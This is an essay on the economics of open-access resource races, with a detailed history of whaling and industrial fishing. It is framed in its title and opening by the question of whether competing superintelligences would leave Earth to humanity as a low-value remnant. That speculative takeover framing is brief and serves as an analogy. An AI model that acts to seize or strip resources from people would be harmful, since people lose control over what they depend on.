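# Historical races for open-access resources: when low-value reserves survived, and what that suggests for Earth under competing superintelligences

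## Open access and the stock that is not worth taking

When rivals race for a resource that none of them controls, they usually take the best part quickly and sometimes leave the poorest or most remote part alone. Some people expect competing superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly every task) to leave Earth to humanity in the same way, because Earth catches only a tiny fraction of the sunlight such systems could collect.

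Whalers, fishing fleets, American settlers and European colonial powers all raced for open-access resources. Economists have a theory of where such races stop, which they first developed for fisheries.

A resource is open access when anyone may exploit it and no one can exclude others. Fish in unregulated seas are the usual example. Under common property, a group holds the resource and sets rules for its use, as when a village limits how many cows each household may put on the pasture. Older writing confuses the two. Gordon (1954), the article that founded modern fisheries economics, is titled *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* but is about fishing grounds open to everyone. A year earlier, Gordon had called such grounds "the common property of all who may wish to use them", a description of open access that Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) quote in *Building Integrated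 Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. A law or a legal owner does not always end open access. Taylor and Weder (2023) point out in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* that hunters face open access in practice wherever the regulator cannot watch them or the resource's price is too low.

Rent is what a resource yields above the full cost of exploiting it. Full cost includes what the same ships and crews could have earned doing something else, so a fleet that earns no rent still covers its expenses but does no better than it would have in other work. Rent dissipation is the loss of that surplus as rivals spend it racing one another. Gordon thought that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent".

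### Where the race stops

In the summer of 1951, Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for the Canadian fisheries department. He found, Parent and colleagues write, that lobster landings had not risen in years although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. His explanation was that a newcomer joins if the average boat brings in more than a boat costs, and ignores how much his own boat reduces everyone else's catch. So boats keep arriving until the average boat only just covers its costs, and by then the surplus has gone. The Danish economist Jens Warming had published a very similar analysis in 1911, according to *On “commons” and New Institutional Economics*, but economists took up Gordon's.

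Today's textbook version is called the Gordon–Schaefer model. Gordon assumed that the fish population fell in a straight line as the catch rose. In 1957 the biologist Milner Schaefer replaced this assumption with a proper model of population growth, and his version is easier to derive.

Start with an animal population S in a sea that can support at most K. Left alone, it grows each year by

rS(1 − S/K),

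where r is the growth rate when animals are few and space is plentiful. Growth is nil when the sea is empty, nil again when it is full, and greatest at half of K. Next, let E be the fishing effort, counted in ship-days. The yearly catch is

qES,

where q is the fraction of the stock that one ship takes in one day. Each animal sells for a price p and each ship-day costs c, so the fleet's yearly profit is pqES − cE, which is the same as E(pqS − c). The bracket settles everything. While pqS exceeds c, a day at sea earns more than it costs and ships keep coming. Once pqS falls to c, nobody gains by adding a day. The race therefore stops growing at

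S = c/(pq).

Economists call this point the bionomic equilibrium; break-even stock is a plainer name. The animals still alive at that point are the remnant.

An invented whale stock can serve as an example. The ocean holds K = 100,000 whales, a whale sells for $10,000, and a ship-day costs $5,000. A ship catches a fraction q = 0.00002 of the stock each day, and the stock's intrinsic growth rate r is 0.05 a year. On the first day of whaling, a ship takes two whales and earns $20,000, four times its cost, so other ships join. The break-even stock is 5,000 / (10,000 × 0.00002), or 25,000 whales, at which a ship needs two days to catch each whale. A stock of that size adds about 940 whales a year. A fleet that catches exactly that number works 1,875 ship-days a year, and its revenue and costs are both about $9.4 million.

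| Stock held at | Whales per ship-day | Ship-days a year | Whales a year | Rent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 (most rent) | 1.25 | 938 | 1,172 | $7.0 million |
| 50,000 (most whales) | 1.0 | 1,250 | 1,250 | $6.25 million |
| 25,000 (open access) | 0.5 | 1,875 | 938 | none |

A single owner who wanted the largest steady income would keep 62,500 whales in the sea and catch more whales than the open-access fleet with half as many ships. That owner would earn $7 million a year more than the fleet, which is the rent lost to competition under open access.

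Neither restraint nor biology determines the size of the remnant of 25,000. The growth rate r does not appear in c/(pq), so a species that breeds slowly keeps the same number of survivors as one that breeds fast, though it supports a smaller yearly catch. The size of the stock relative to other stocks does not appear either, but other stocks affect c. If a ship could earn $12,000 a day on a better ground, then a day spent on these whales really costs $12,000, and whalers will leave 60,000 of them alone. But as the better ground is depleted and its earnings drop back towards $5,000 a day, the ships return and the remnant shrinks to 25,000. In Gordon's analysis, fishermen spread over grounds of different quality in this way until the rent was gone from all of them. Whalers did much the same with species, moving down from the most profitable to the next.

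Better equipment quickly lowers the break-even stock. If the cost of running a ship halves to $2,500 a day, and better engines and harpoons double q, the break-even stock falls to 2,500 / (10,000 × 0.00004), or 6,250 whales. Each change halves the stock, so together they cut it to a quarter. A stock that small grows by only about 290 whales a year, so the improved fleet ends up with less than a third of its former catch.

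### How fast catches fall as animals thin out

All this assumes that a ship's daily catch is proportional to the stock, so that halving the number of whales halves the catch. For some animals this assumption is badly wrong, and the size of the surviving stock depends heavily on how the catch changes as the stock shrinks.

The economist Vernon Smith had concluded that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction could be the best policy even for society as a whole. Hans-Werner Sinn's *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982) traced that conclusion to Smith's assumption that the fish stock works like capital in a factory, so that doubling both the fishermen and the fish exactly doubles the catch. Under that assumption, each extra fisherman on a given stock catches less than the one before, and the first few always do well. However scarce the fish become, a small enough crew can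 still profit from them, so no stock is too small to be worth fishing.

Sinn thought this was "doing mathematics, not economics". The ocean does not double along with the fishermen. If the same sea holds twice as many fish, each fisherman does better, so the catch should more than double. He therefore let the catch equal LQ^β, where L is labour (standing for all the fleet's inputs), Q is the stock and β is a positive number that says how fast catches fall as the stock thins. If y is the cost of a unit of labour, meaning what it could produce elsewhere, and v is the price of the catch, then harvesting cannot pay once Q is below

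(y/v)^(1/β).

At least that much of the stock is never worth taking, whether it is open to everyone, privately owned, or managed by a social planner. An owner or planner has an additional reason to stop, because an animal left alive may be worth something later. Under open access nobody can count on getting that later value, so harvesting continues until the stock falls to the threshold.

To see how β affects the threshold, we can measure the stock as a share of its unexploited size and choose units so that one unit of labour takes one unit of catch from a full sea. In the earlier whale example, a ship-day cost $5,000 and at first brought in $20,000, so y/v = 0.25. With β = 1 the threshold is 25% of the unexploited stock, the same 25,000 whales as before. It falls to about 6% with β = 0.5, and with β = 0.2 it is 0.25 to the fifth power, about 0.1%, or some 98 whales out of 100,000.

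A β of 0.2 means that halving the stock cuts the daily catch by only 13%. This is roughly the situation with animals that herd or school, because they bunch together even when few remain, and a crew that finds one finds many. Sinn accepted that for species like the Peruvian anchovy the catch per worker may stay high "right down to the last catch", and that his result then fails. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give β = 0 as the limiting case, where the cost of catching a fish does not depend on how many there are, so either the whole stock is worth taking or none of it is.

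A low-value reserve might last either because it is worth little to begin with or because the last of it costs far more to find than the first. Animals spread thinly over an ocean are protected by the cost of finding the last of them, but anchovies are protected only by their low value, so a rise in price can leave them unprotected.

### What defeats a remnant

The break-even stock may be too small for a species to survive. If a species needs 1,000 individuals to find mates and avoid inbreeding, a break-even stock of 98 won't prevent its extinction. Whaling would remain profitable well after the population had become too small to recover. Sinn regarded this as perhaps a more important route to extinction than herding, and noted that Gould in 1972 and Berck in 1979 had already studied it for free-access harvesting. The hunters may even stop while some animals remain, and the species still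 dies out. Taylor and Weder call such a species a "dead man walking"; biologists speak of an extinction debt.

Prices can rise as a resource becomes rarer. The whale example held p at $10,000, as though buyers could switch to a substitute. Suppose instead that the price doubles each time the stock halves. A ship then catches half as many whales a day but sells each for twice as much, so it brings in $20,000 a day whether there are 100,000 whales in the sea or 100. Since its daily cost is $5,000, whaling stays profitable however few whales remain, and there is no break-even stock.

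Taylor and Weder build their general model of extinction on a demand of just this kind. Their consumers spend a fixed share of their income on the harvested good, whatever it costs. Under open access that implies a fixed number of hunters, who take a fixed fraction of the surviving stock every year. Call the fraction h. It rises with the number of workers, their productivity, the efficiency of the hunting gear and the consumers' taste for the product. Against it stands a growth curve that allows for a smallest viable population M:

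G(S) = rS(1 − S/K)(S/M − 1).

Below M the population shrinks even if nobody hunts it. The ratio v = M/K measures how vulnerable the species is, and extinction becomes certain when

h > r(1 − v)²/(4v).

The right-hand side is the population's maximum growth rate in proportion to its size. At v = 0.1 it is about 2r. If farms and roads then split the habitat into two halves that animals cannot cross between, each half supports half as many animals while M stays the same, so v doubles to 0.2 and the limit drops to 0.8r. Hunting at a rate of r a year, which was sustainable in the undivided habitat, then drives both populations to extinction.

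Hunting below the limit also does harm. Take v = 0.1 and h = r. The population settles at about 87% of K, which looks healthy, but the level below which it cannot recover rises from 10% of K to about 23%, because hunters take animals that a shrunken population would need. A disease or a run of bad winters that the species would have survived unhunted can then wipe it out. Taylor and Weder list four ways to extinction: natural shocks alone, natural shocks to a stock that hunting has thinned, hunting that outruns growth, and loss of habitat.

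A fixed share of spending also links different species. When one becomes scarce, buyers spend more on those that remain, which increases the pressure on each. Taylor and Weder call this demand concentration and think it may explain the serial depletion they find among sharks. In serial depletion, species are exhausted one after another, starting with the slowest breeders, while total catches can hold up well and hide each stock's decline.

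How far this undermines the remnant in practice depends on whether buyers have substitutes. Buyers of whale oil eventually did. Buyers of a luxury valued partly for its rarity may never have one, and in that case the cost of taking the remnant does not protect it.

Cheaper technology changes c and q directly, as the whale example showed, but it need not be hunting gear. Taylor and Weder link the extinction of the passenger pigeon to the telegraph, which brought hunters quick news of where the birds were. Such news is especially dangerous to a remnant that survives because it is hard to find.

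A subsidy has the same effect as a fall in costs. If a government pays $4,000 of the $5,000 that a ship-day costs, the whalers' break-even stock drops from 25,000 to 5,000, and if it pays the whole cost, the break-even stock falls to zero. The whaling is then a loss to the country as a whole, but not to the whalers, who decide when to stop. Pre-emptive claims, in which a claimant takes territory before it is profitable in order to keep a rival out, work in a similar way. Because the claimant accepts a loss today, the land's low current earnings no longer protect it.

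Past spending can act like a subsidy too. In *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979) studied an owner whose ships can only be used for fishing and have no resale value. Before he builds the ships, he has to count their price as a cost of fishing. Afterward only running costs such as fuel and wages matter, so the most profitable stock for him to keep is lower than it would be if he could resell the ships. Rivals who already own ships also ignore what they paid for them. If the ship itself accounts for $2,000 of the $5,000 cost of a ship-day, whalers will keep going as long as a day brings in $3,000, and the stock will sink to 15,000 before it recovers, if it does, as the ships wear out. An overbuilt fleet can therefore cut well into a remnant that no one would have built a fleet to take.

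### When even an owner would take the last one

In two 1973 articles, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that giving a resource to an owner, the natural remedy for a race, is not always enough. Munro and Sumaila recall that the articles "caused something of a sensation".

Consider an owner with no rivals who wants the greatest present value from his whales. Money that he earns now he can invest at some rate δ, the discount rate. A whale that he leaves in the sea is an investment as well, and it pays in two ways. It breeds, at a rate that can never exceed r. And it makes the stock denser, which makes all his other whales cheaper to catch. If catching costs play no part, only breeding counts, and an owner with δ above r earns more from every whale by killing it and banking the proceeds. Where catching does get cheaper as the stock grows, Clark's condition is stricter. Extinction is the most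 profitable course if

- the price exceeds the cost of catching even the last animal, and
- δ is greater than 2r.

The factor of two arises because a living whale earns a return both by breeding and by keeping the stock denser, which makes whales cheaper to catch. Breeding returns at most r. The saving from a denser stock adds at most another r, so long as the last animal is still worth catching and costs climb ever more steeply as the stock thins. An owner who can earn more than 2r elsewhere therefore has no reason to keep any whales.

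At the earlier example's 5% growth rate, the condition would require a discount rate above 10%. Clark studied the blue whale. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, rebuilt Clark's case as a simulation with a maximum growth rate of about 10%, which would raise the threshold to about 20%. He also complained that readers had come to treat a theoretical construction as the truth about how exploiters behave.

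The requirement that the last animal be profitable to kill is easy to overlook, and it is the harder one to meet for whales scattered over an ocean. In the whale example, the cost of a kill rises without limit as whales become rare, so an owner would leave at least 25,000 alive at any discount rate. In 1955 Anthony Scott had described the owner who would go that low, one who cares only about the current season and immediately reduces the stock to the same break-even level that open access would reach.

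Whether owners of real fisheries would ever choose extinction is still in dispute. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues claimed, using evidence from actual fisheries, that value-maximising owners would keep large stocks and that there was no threat of extinction, even with high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied in 2010 that the answer depends on how the catch rises with effort (to the power α) and with the stock (to the power β). They showed that driving the resource to extinction is never optimal if α + β is greater than 1, but is optimal under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates if the sum is 1 or less. Sinn and Smith disagreed because the sum is above 1 in Sinn's model, where α is 1 and β is above zero, and exactly 1 in Smith's. The estimated sum was also exactly 1 for one of the fisheries that Grafton's group had modelled.

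These results change once the model includes a minimum viable population. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that if the starting stock is close enough to that minimum, and it pays to take at least some animals below it, a sole owner does best by wiping the species out. This holds even at low discount rates and even if the cost of harvesting the last animal is infinite. Near the minimum, the population grows so slowly that the owner would wait almost indefinitely for a stock worth harvesting, whereas the few remaining animals can be sold now. Cropper adds that earlier open-access harvesting may well have left the stock near the minimum. An owner who takes over after such harvesting may therefore profit most by killing the remaining animals.

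## Whaling, from the Arctic bowhead to the Antarctic minke

A whale's value depended on its oil and its baleen (the horny plates that many whales strain food through, which merchants sold as whalebone). The cost of catching it depended largely on how fast it swam and whether it floated when dead. For centuries whalers could take only the slow ones. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Whales and Whaling*, describe a progression from whales found dead to slow swimmers to fast ones, and think that cost guided the choice of prey more than value did. Before 1868 whalers systematically hunted only five species: the sperm, bowhead and right whales, with humpbacks and grays as second choices. They did not hunt the others systematically until someone found a cheap way to kill them.

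### The bowhead east of Greenland

Bowhead whales live along the edge of the Arctic ice. They were easy to hunt because they are slow and docile, float when dead, and gather in narrow stretches of open water between the floes, where crews knew to look. *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911* (Allen and Keay, 2006) follows the stock between the east coast of Greenland and Spitsbergen. Intensive hunting there began by 1611. In 1911 a British whaling ship spent a whole season off east Greenland without seeing a bowhead.

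Nobody counted the whales at the time, so Allen and Keay worked out the original stock from the catch. Using port records and ships' logs, and filling the gaps with estimates, they put the number of whales landed over three centuries at about 120,500. The Dutch took roughly 65% of these, the British 16% and the Germans 14%. Allen and Keay assumed that for every ten whales landed, two more died of their wounds and sank or drifted away. They combined these figures with a population model in which 5% of adults die each year, young whales mature at 15, and births outpace deaths by at most 2% a year. In this model, a stock that supplied such a catch and still had 1,000 survivors in 1911 must have started with about 52,500 adults.

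Earlier researchers had put the original stock between 24,000 and 46,000. Allen and Keay's estimate hardly changes if 100 or 5,000 whales survived in 1911 instead of 1,000, but it depends on how fast bowheads breed. Their estimate is about 33,000 if the stock could grow by 5% a year and about 65,000 if it could grow by only 1%.

In their model, the stock grew fastest at 38,000 adults, by about 535 whales a year. If whalers had kept it at that size, they could have landed about 450 a year indefinitely, allowing for whales struck and lost. They actually landed an average of 544 a year between 1611 and 1828, not much more than that. But they landed about 1,500 a year in the 1680s, and once the stock had fallen well below 38,000, it replaced fewer whales each year. About 7,900 adults were left by 1803, and about 1,100 by 1828.

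The whale stock never settled at a level where voyages just broke even. Allen and Keay found that the population fell through almost the whole period, and that the few pauses had outside causes. European wars disrupted Dutch whaling in 1665–67, 1691 and 1710. After 1719 the Dutch sent part of their fleet to Davis Strait, west of Greenland, and the eastern stock grew for 18 years because ships that could do better elsewhere stopped hunting it. The British then arrived in large numbers. Their earlier article, *The First Great Whale Extinction* (2001), attributes the final collapse to the rapid rise in British productivity after 1750, which would have kept lowering the stock at which a voyage was still profitable.

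After 1828 few ships went after these bowheads. A thousand whales in that much ice and water could hardly repay a voyage, but ships kept coming for walrus, seals and other whales, and their crews often killed the bowheads they happened to meet. The expense of finding the last animals protects them only from ships that would have to make the trip just for them.

Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, modelled whether the bowhead would have survived if regulation had aimed only to maximise the early Dutch whaling industry's profits. Under the assumptions fisheries economists usually make, the bowhead would have survived and the whalers would have earned more. Allen and Keay judged those assumptions implausible for this industry. Under more historically realistic ones, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales.

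That result is less surprising given how slowly the animal's population grows. Because the maximum growth rate is 2% a year, Clark's owner would kill them all at any discount rate above only about 4%. (This threshold is rough, because Clark derived it for a simpler growth curve.) Clark also required that even the last animal be worth catching, which may well have been true of whales that crowd into gaps in the ice.

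### What the American whalers left

The American fleet hunted over a much wider area. It peaked in the early 1850s and shrank steeply after 1860, and many historians have concluded that it was running out of whales. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, tested this explanation species by species. They took biologists' estimates of each stock before large-scale American hunting, and estimated the number killed from the oil that ships brought home. For sperm whales, they divided the oil landed by 33.6 barrels a whale, the average from 735 voyages, and added a tenth for whales that escaped and died. They estimated that Americans killed 177,000 sperm whales between 1805 and 1900, and that all nations together killed about 236,000.

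| Whale | Stock before American hunting | Killed in the nineteenth century |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm | 1.8–2.4 million | 184,000–331,000 |
| Humpback | 100,000–150,000 | perhaps 35,000 |
| Right, with Atlantic bowhead | about 177,000 | up to 118,000 |
| Western Arctic bowhead | 20,000–40,000 | 18,700 (1848 to the First World War) |
| California gray | 15,000–20,000 | 8,200, besides starved calves |

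Nineteenth-century whaling did not endanger sperm whales. It killed between 8% and 18% of the stock over the whole century, and less than half a percent even in 1837, the biggest American year. Whalers also preferred bulls, which yield about four times as much oil as cows, and at least 42% of the whales in one sample of 111 were large bulls. Killing bulls did little to slow breeding, because one bull mates with many cows and another soon replaces him. If hunters had been thinning out the older animals, the average oil yield per whale would have fallen, but it showed no downward trend from 1816 to 1925.

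The other whales were more vulnerable, and some hunting methods made this worse. Gray whales calve in a few shallow bays in Baja California. After whalers learned to enter these bays, nearly all the whales they killed there were females, many of them pregnant or nursing, and almost all the orphaned calves starved. The hunt lasted about thirty years. Davis and colleagues think whalers stopped just in time to save the species, because the remaining grays were no longer worth hunting. They had become scarce and costly to catch, and the market for their poor oil was weakening.

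The western Arctic bowhead population fell to about 3,000 by 1915. But the productivity of ships from New Bedford, the main American whaling port, did not clearly drop in those waters until the early 1880s, when hardly any of them still went there. Davis and colleagues therefore reject scarcity as the reason American whaling declined. Their *Modern Whaling* chapter points to petroleum, which undercut whale oil until only the demand for baleen kept the bowhead and right whalers in business.

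They are less sure about right whales. Their figure of 118,000 dead is based on what remained after they subtracted their estimates for the other species, and that remainder includes oil from walruses and pilot whales. By the 1930s right whales had become so rare that the whaling nations agreed to protect them. Drew, López and colleagues go further in *Collateral damage to marine and terrestrial ecosystems from Yankee whaling*, arguing that American whalers moved from species to species and from area to area as they overexploited them. Both accounts may be right. Crews could exhaust one ground after another, or make the whales there too wary to approach, while the price of oil determined how many ships went out.

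### How steam opened the rorquals

Throughout this time whalers sailed past huge numbers of blue, fin and sei whales. These, like the minke, are rorquals, a family of long, fast whales. By one set of estimates they cruise at about 20 miles an hour, against 6 or 7 for right whales and bowheads. The whalers threw their harpoons by hand from rowing boats about half as long as an ordinary right whale. Rorquals were "too formidable to attack with safety", according to the journal of an 1822 voyage. In the 1890s a Scottish party that had gone to the Antarctic for right whales found none and tried a blue whale instead. Three boats put three harpoons and many explosive lances into it and passed the lines to their 340-ton steamer. The whale then towed the steamer and all three boats for fourteen hours, until the ship reversed its engines and the lines broke.

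A bigger gun alone was not enough to catch rorquals, because they sank when killed. The American captain Thomas Welcome Roys built one, and on his first voyage with it his crew shot 52 whales and lost them all.

The Norwegian Svend Foyn solved the remaining problems in the 1860s (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter 1997, *Modern Whaling*). He mounted a cannon in the bow of a small, fast steamer and fired a heavy harpoon with an explosive charge. A cable five inches thick ran from the harpoon up to the mast and down to a set of springs in the hold, so the crew could play a wounded whale like a fish on a rod. A steam winch then held up the carcass or hauled it back from the bottom. In the 1880s whalers began to pump dead whales full of compressed air, so they could mark the floating body and go after the next one.

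All this made whaling both possible and much cheaper. A steam catcher needed a crew of six to twelve and in the early days went out for a day at a time, whereas American whaleships stayed out for three or four years. Norwegian wages were also low. An average worker earned about $137 a year around 1868, when an American seaman earned $216 to $300 with board. Norwegians could therefore profit from inferior oil in a falling market. Between 1868 and 1904 they killed about 18,000 whales off Finnmark, Norway's northern coast, until the government banned whaling there. It did so partly for conservation and partly because herring fishermen believed that the herring would disappear with the whales. The dispute turned violent enough that at least one whaling station was destroyed.

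The whalers moved on to Iceland, Newfoundland, Japan and elsewhere. Whale oil then became more valuable because hydrogenation, an early twentieth-century process that hardens liquid oils into fat, made it usable in soap and margarine. From 1929, manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone. Foyn's equipment had already allowed whalers to catch the fast-swimming rorquals, and demand for margarine made it worth travelling to the Antarctic, which had the largest stock of them on Earth.

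### The Antarctic race

Antarctic whaling began under regulation rather than as open access. The first modern station opened on the British island of South Georgia in 1904, and the British governor limited the number of licences, forbade the killing of calves and their mothers, and pressed whalers to use the whole carcass. The whalers could not simply go elsewhere, because whale oil spoils unless the carcass is processed quickly, and a catcher boat could tow whales only a limited distance. Factory ships, large freighters that processed whales alongside the hull, extended the whalers' range but still needed a sheltered bay, usually in British territory.

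That restriction ended in 1925 with the stern slipway, a ramp that let a winch haul a whole whale onto the deck. Factory ships with slipways could work on the high seas, outside British control. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales in 1925 to 40,201 in 1931, and almost three-quarters of the 1931 catch were blue whales.

So much oil ruined the price. Norway kept its ships at home the next season, and although the British fleet kept hunting, the catch fell to 9,572 whales. Some in the industry, including Unilever, the largest buyer of whale oil, thought market forces would prevent the destruction of the stocks. But demand recovered with the world economy, and new competitors arrived. Germany wanted to save foreign currency and be able to feed itself in a war, so it forced Unilever to finance a German whaling fleet. Japan also expanded, and refused the quotas and short seasons that Norway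 and Britain accepted. In 1937–38 the whalers killed 46,039 whales, the most in any Antarctic season. The next year they sent more catchers but killed far fewer whales. The share of blue whales in the catch dropped sharply that year, and the share of fin whales fell a year later.

The Second World War destroyed most of the factory ships and gave the whales a rest, but one far too short for them to recover. In 1946 the whaling countries agreed to form the International Whaling Commission, which set seasons, minimum lengths and a limit on the total Antarctic catch. Any member could exempt itself from a rule by objecting to it. When the Commission voted in 1954 to protect blue whales in part of the Antarctic, a single Dutch objection defeated the measure.

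The Commission counted the total catch in Blue Whale Units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, ratios that roughly matched the oil each species yielded. For many years all fleets hunted against a single quota, and the season closed when they reached it. The whaling countries later divided the quota into national shares.

A joint quota limits the total catch, but fleets still race for shares of it. Suppose fifteen equal fleets share a quota of 15,000 units, so each takes 1,000. If one fleet buys catchers that kill whales 20% faster, it ends the season with about 1,184 units and the others with about 987. So the others buy faster catchers too. Each fleet then takes 1,000 units again, but the season is a sixth shorter and the more expensive ships stand idle for the rest of the year. The extra spending uses up the rent that the quota was supposed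 to protect, and owners with expensive ships to pay for are hard to persuade that next year's quota should be smaller.

The unit also gave the fleets no reason to spare any species, however rare, since a blue whale counted the same whether there were 200,000 of them or 2,000. The fleets depleted the species one after another, concentrating on blue whales, then fins, then seis. They still took any blue whales they could find after turning to fins.

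The invented whale stock from the previous section shows why. Whalers who hunted only that stock stopped when 25,000 whales were left. Suppose instead that they live off a second, more common species. When a ship meets one of the rare whales, killing it takes perhaps a tenth of a day, which costs $500 at $5,000 a day, and brings in $10,000. Income from the common species already covers the cost of searching, so the rare whales are worth killing however few are left, and their stock has no break-even level. Whalers killed the last bowheads east of Greenland in much the same way.

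Between 1904 and 1978, according to Davis and colleagues, whalers killed 331,000 blue whales and 692,000 fin whales in the Antarctic, more than the roughly 270,000 and 607,000 that had originally lived in the entire Southern Hemisphere. By the same estimates, about 130,000 fin whales (a fifth of the original number) and 7,000 to 8,000 blue whales (about 3%) remained in 1978. Whalers also killed roughly 200,000 sei whales in southern waters over the century, most of them after fin whales had become scarce.

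Antarctic whalers turned to the minke last. It weighs about ten tons, a fifteenth as much as a blue whale, and the Blue Whale Unit did not include it. Whalers passed it by for more than sixty years, although it was abundant, easy to reach and easy to catch with the equipment they had. In the early 1970s, when the larger whales were gone or protected, the Japanese and Soviet fleets began to hunt it in earnest, and whalers killed more than 100,000 in the Southern Hemisphere by the end of the century. The minke is the clearest low-value reserve in the history of whaling. It had been safe because hunting it took time away from hunting blue, fin and sei whales, and it lost that protection when hardly any of those were left.

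Whalers killed about 2.9 million large whales worldwide in the twentieth century, at least seven times as many as in the nineteenth. The Soviet Union killed 534,204 of them and did not report 178,811, a third of its catch. The unreported kills included fully protected species. Davis and colleagues cite a report that a single Soviet ship killed 1,200 right whales in the 1961–62 season, about three decades after the whaling countries had agreed to stop hunting them. By then right whales were too rare to support a commercial fleet. Soviet fleets worked to state production targets, so a whale's value mattered less to them.

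### Lost profit or the moratorium

In the early 1960s the Commission asked an independent panel, the Committee of Three, to estimate the Antarctic stocks. In response to the panel's bleak findings, the members gave the blue whale complete protection in 1965, adopted separate quotas for each species in 1970, and set up a system for monitoring one another's fleets. In 1982 the Commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling from 1986, a decision usually called the moratorium.

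By then many countries had already given up whaling as catches fell, and in 1978 Japan and the Soviet Union together took 80% of the members' catch. Schneider and Pearce's *What Saved the Whales?* (2004) accordingly credits lost profit more than the moratorium. The dates support this for blue and fin whales, since the hunt for them had collapsed long before 1986. But lost profit stopped the whalers very late. If Unilever's market forces did save the blue whale, they did so when about 3% of the stock was left, and only with the help of a ban on hunting it.

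Lost profit explains the minke case much less well. When the moratorium took effect, minkes were still numerous and fleets were still hunting them. Norway returned to whaling in 1992. Japan kept killing whales under a permit for scientific research, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Neither country had lost interest in the product, but Japanese whaling has had state support, so its persistence does not prove that the hunt was profitable.

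The reason whaling stopped also affects how far a whale population can recover. When whalers leave because whales are scarce, the stock can grow back only until it is worth hunting again. Further recovery requires either a lasting fall in demand or a rule that keeps whalers out. Whale oil saw a lasting fall in demand because vegetable oils replaced it in soap and margarine, but Norway and Japan still had buyers for whale meat, so the whales hunted for meat needed a rule.

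### Which remnants recovered

Minkes fared best because whalers reached them last. Surveys between 1992 and 2004 put the Antarctic population at about 515,000. Blue whales are still rare. The estimate of 7,000 to 8,000 for 1978 was probably too high for the Antarctic subspecies, because surveys in the late 1990s found only about 2,300, although the population was growing.

Whalers abandoned the gray whales of the eastern Pacific in the 1870s. The population recovered completely, and the United States took it off its endangered species list in 1994. Gray whales gather in a few bays, which had made them easy to kill but may have helped them recover, since even a small number of survivors could find mates there. Right whales, scattered over wide oceans, lacked this advantage. However, Stewart (2025) reports that gray whales have been in steep decline for six years, perhaps because the population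 was near carrying capacity when food became scarcer in a warming Arctic.

Bowheads offer the best natural experiment because whalers hunted several separate stocks of the species, and the stocks fared very differently. Freymueller, Lorenzen, Ayre and colleagues reconstructed the daily positions and catches of more than 700 whaling voyages from their logbooks. They found that whalers reached all but the most isolated bowhead habitats within a century, but that heavy sea ice delayed them in some places and kept their catches down. These refuges were larger and lasted longer in the stocks that are recovering faster today. Only two of the four stocks, those off Alaska and West Greenland, are recovering, according to Adelaide University's *Bowhead whale recovery reflects century-old whaling patterns* (2026). The stocks off East Greenland and in the Sea of Okhotsk, where the ice gave less protection,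 show little sign of recovery.

Bowhead populations have recovered very unevenly. The Alaskan stock had grown to about 7,800 by the end of the 1980s, according to one estimate cited by Davis and colleagues, and EcoWatch, drawing on the US ocean agency NOAA, has since described it as close to its numbers before commercial whaling. *Bowhead whale*, a profile by NAMMCO, the body through which North Atlantic countries manage marine mammals, gives nearly 8,000 for the North Atlantic in 2016, mainly off eastern Canada and West Greenland. The other two populations have only a few hundred whales each, according to National Geographic's *The ice that once saved bowhead whales is vanishing beneath them*. Nearly two centuries after the large fleets stopped coming, the population east of Greenland is still under 2% of Allen and Keay's estimate for 1611.

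## Open-access fisheries and the refuges of distance and depth

Sea ice delayed the whalers in some places, and the bowheads there have recovered best. Few fish have ice to shelter them, but some live far from any port or far below the surface, which makes them expensive to catch. Distance raises the cost of a day's fishing, the c in the formula for the break-even stock. A boat that fishes for ten days and travels five days each way costs roughly twice as much per day of fishing as one that fishes just outside its harbour. If the two grounds are otherwise alike, fishing on the distant one should stop growing while about twice as many fish are still alive.

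### How far the fleets travelled

Europeans were crossing the Atlantic to catch cod off Newfoundland by the early sixteenth century. Steam trawlers began working around the British Isles in the 1880s. After they thinned out the fish near the coast, the larger trawlers moved into the open North Sea and then on to Portugal and Iceland. After the Second World War, fishing crews gained radar, sonar and radio navigation.

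In *Far from home*, Tickler, Meeuwig and colleagues (2018) calculated how far from home, on average, the industrial fleets of the 20 largest fishing countries caught their fish between 1950 and 2014. These countries take 80% of the world's industrial catch. The study used catch records that the Sea Around Us research group had corrected for unreported fishing and divided among squares of ocean half a degree wide.

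Worldwide, that distance doubled. Industrial fleets worked about 60% of the ice-free ocean in 1950 and about 90% by 1970, and the area has grown only slowly since. For every 1,000 km they travelled, they caught more than 25 tonnes of fish in the early 1950s and about 7 tonnes in 2014. The total industrial catch grew fivefold to 100 million tonnes in 1996, then fell by 18% over the next two decades. Tickler and colleagues think that catches from new grounds had been hiding the decline of the old ones, and that the total began to fall when fleets could no longer find new stocks as fast as they depleted existing ones.

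The fleets of a few countries did most of the travelling. Those of Taiwan, South Korea and Spain now fish more than 3,000 km from home on average, and China's has moved at least 2,000 km farther out since the 1950s. Eleven of the 20 countries barely expanded their range. Peru, for instance, mostly catches anchovies in its own waters.

The 90% figure is probably too high. The method assumes that a fleet catches a species wherever it operates within the species' range, including the sparsely populated edges where fishing may not be profitable. Global Fishing Watch, which tracks ships by the identification signals they broadcast, estimated that vessels fished up to 73% of the ocean in 2016. Tickler and colleagues regard that as a minimum, because some boats carry no transmitter and some crews switch theirs off.

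Ship tracking also shows that distance from port limits some kinds of fishing more than others. According to *Seasonal variability in global industrial fishing effort*, trawlers, boats with fixed gear and coastal purse seiners (which surround a school of fish with a net) work within 600 km of the nearest port. Drifting longliners, high-seas purse seiners and squid boats work at every distance. A remote stretch of seabed may therefore go untrawled while other boats catch the tuna and sharks above it.

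### How deep they fished

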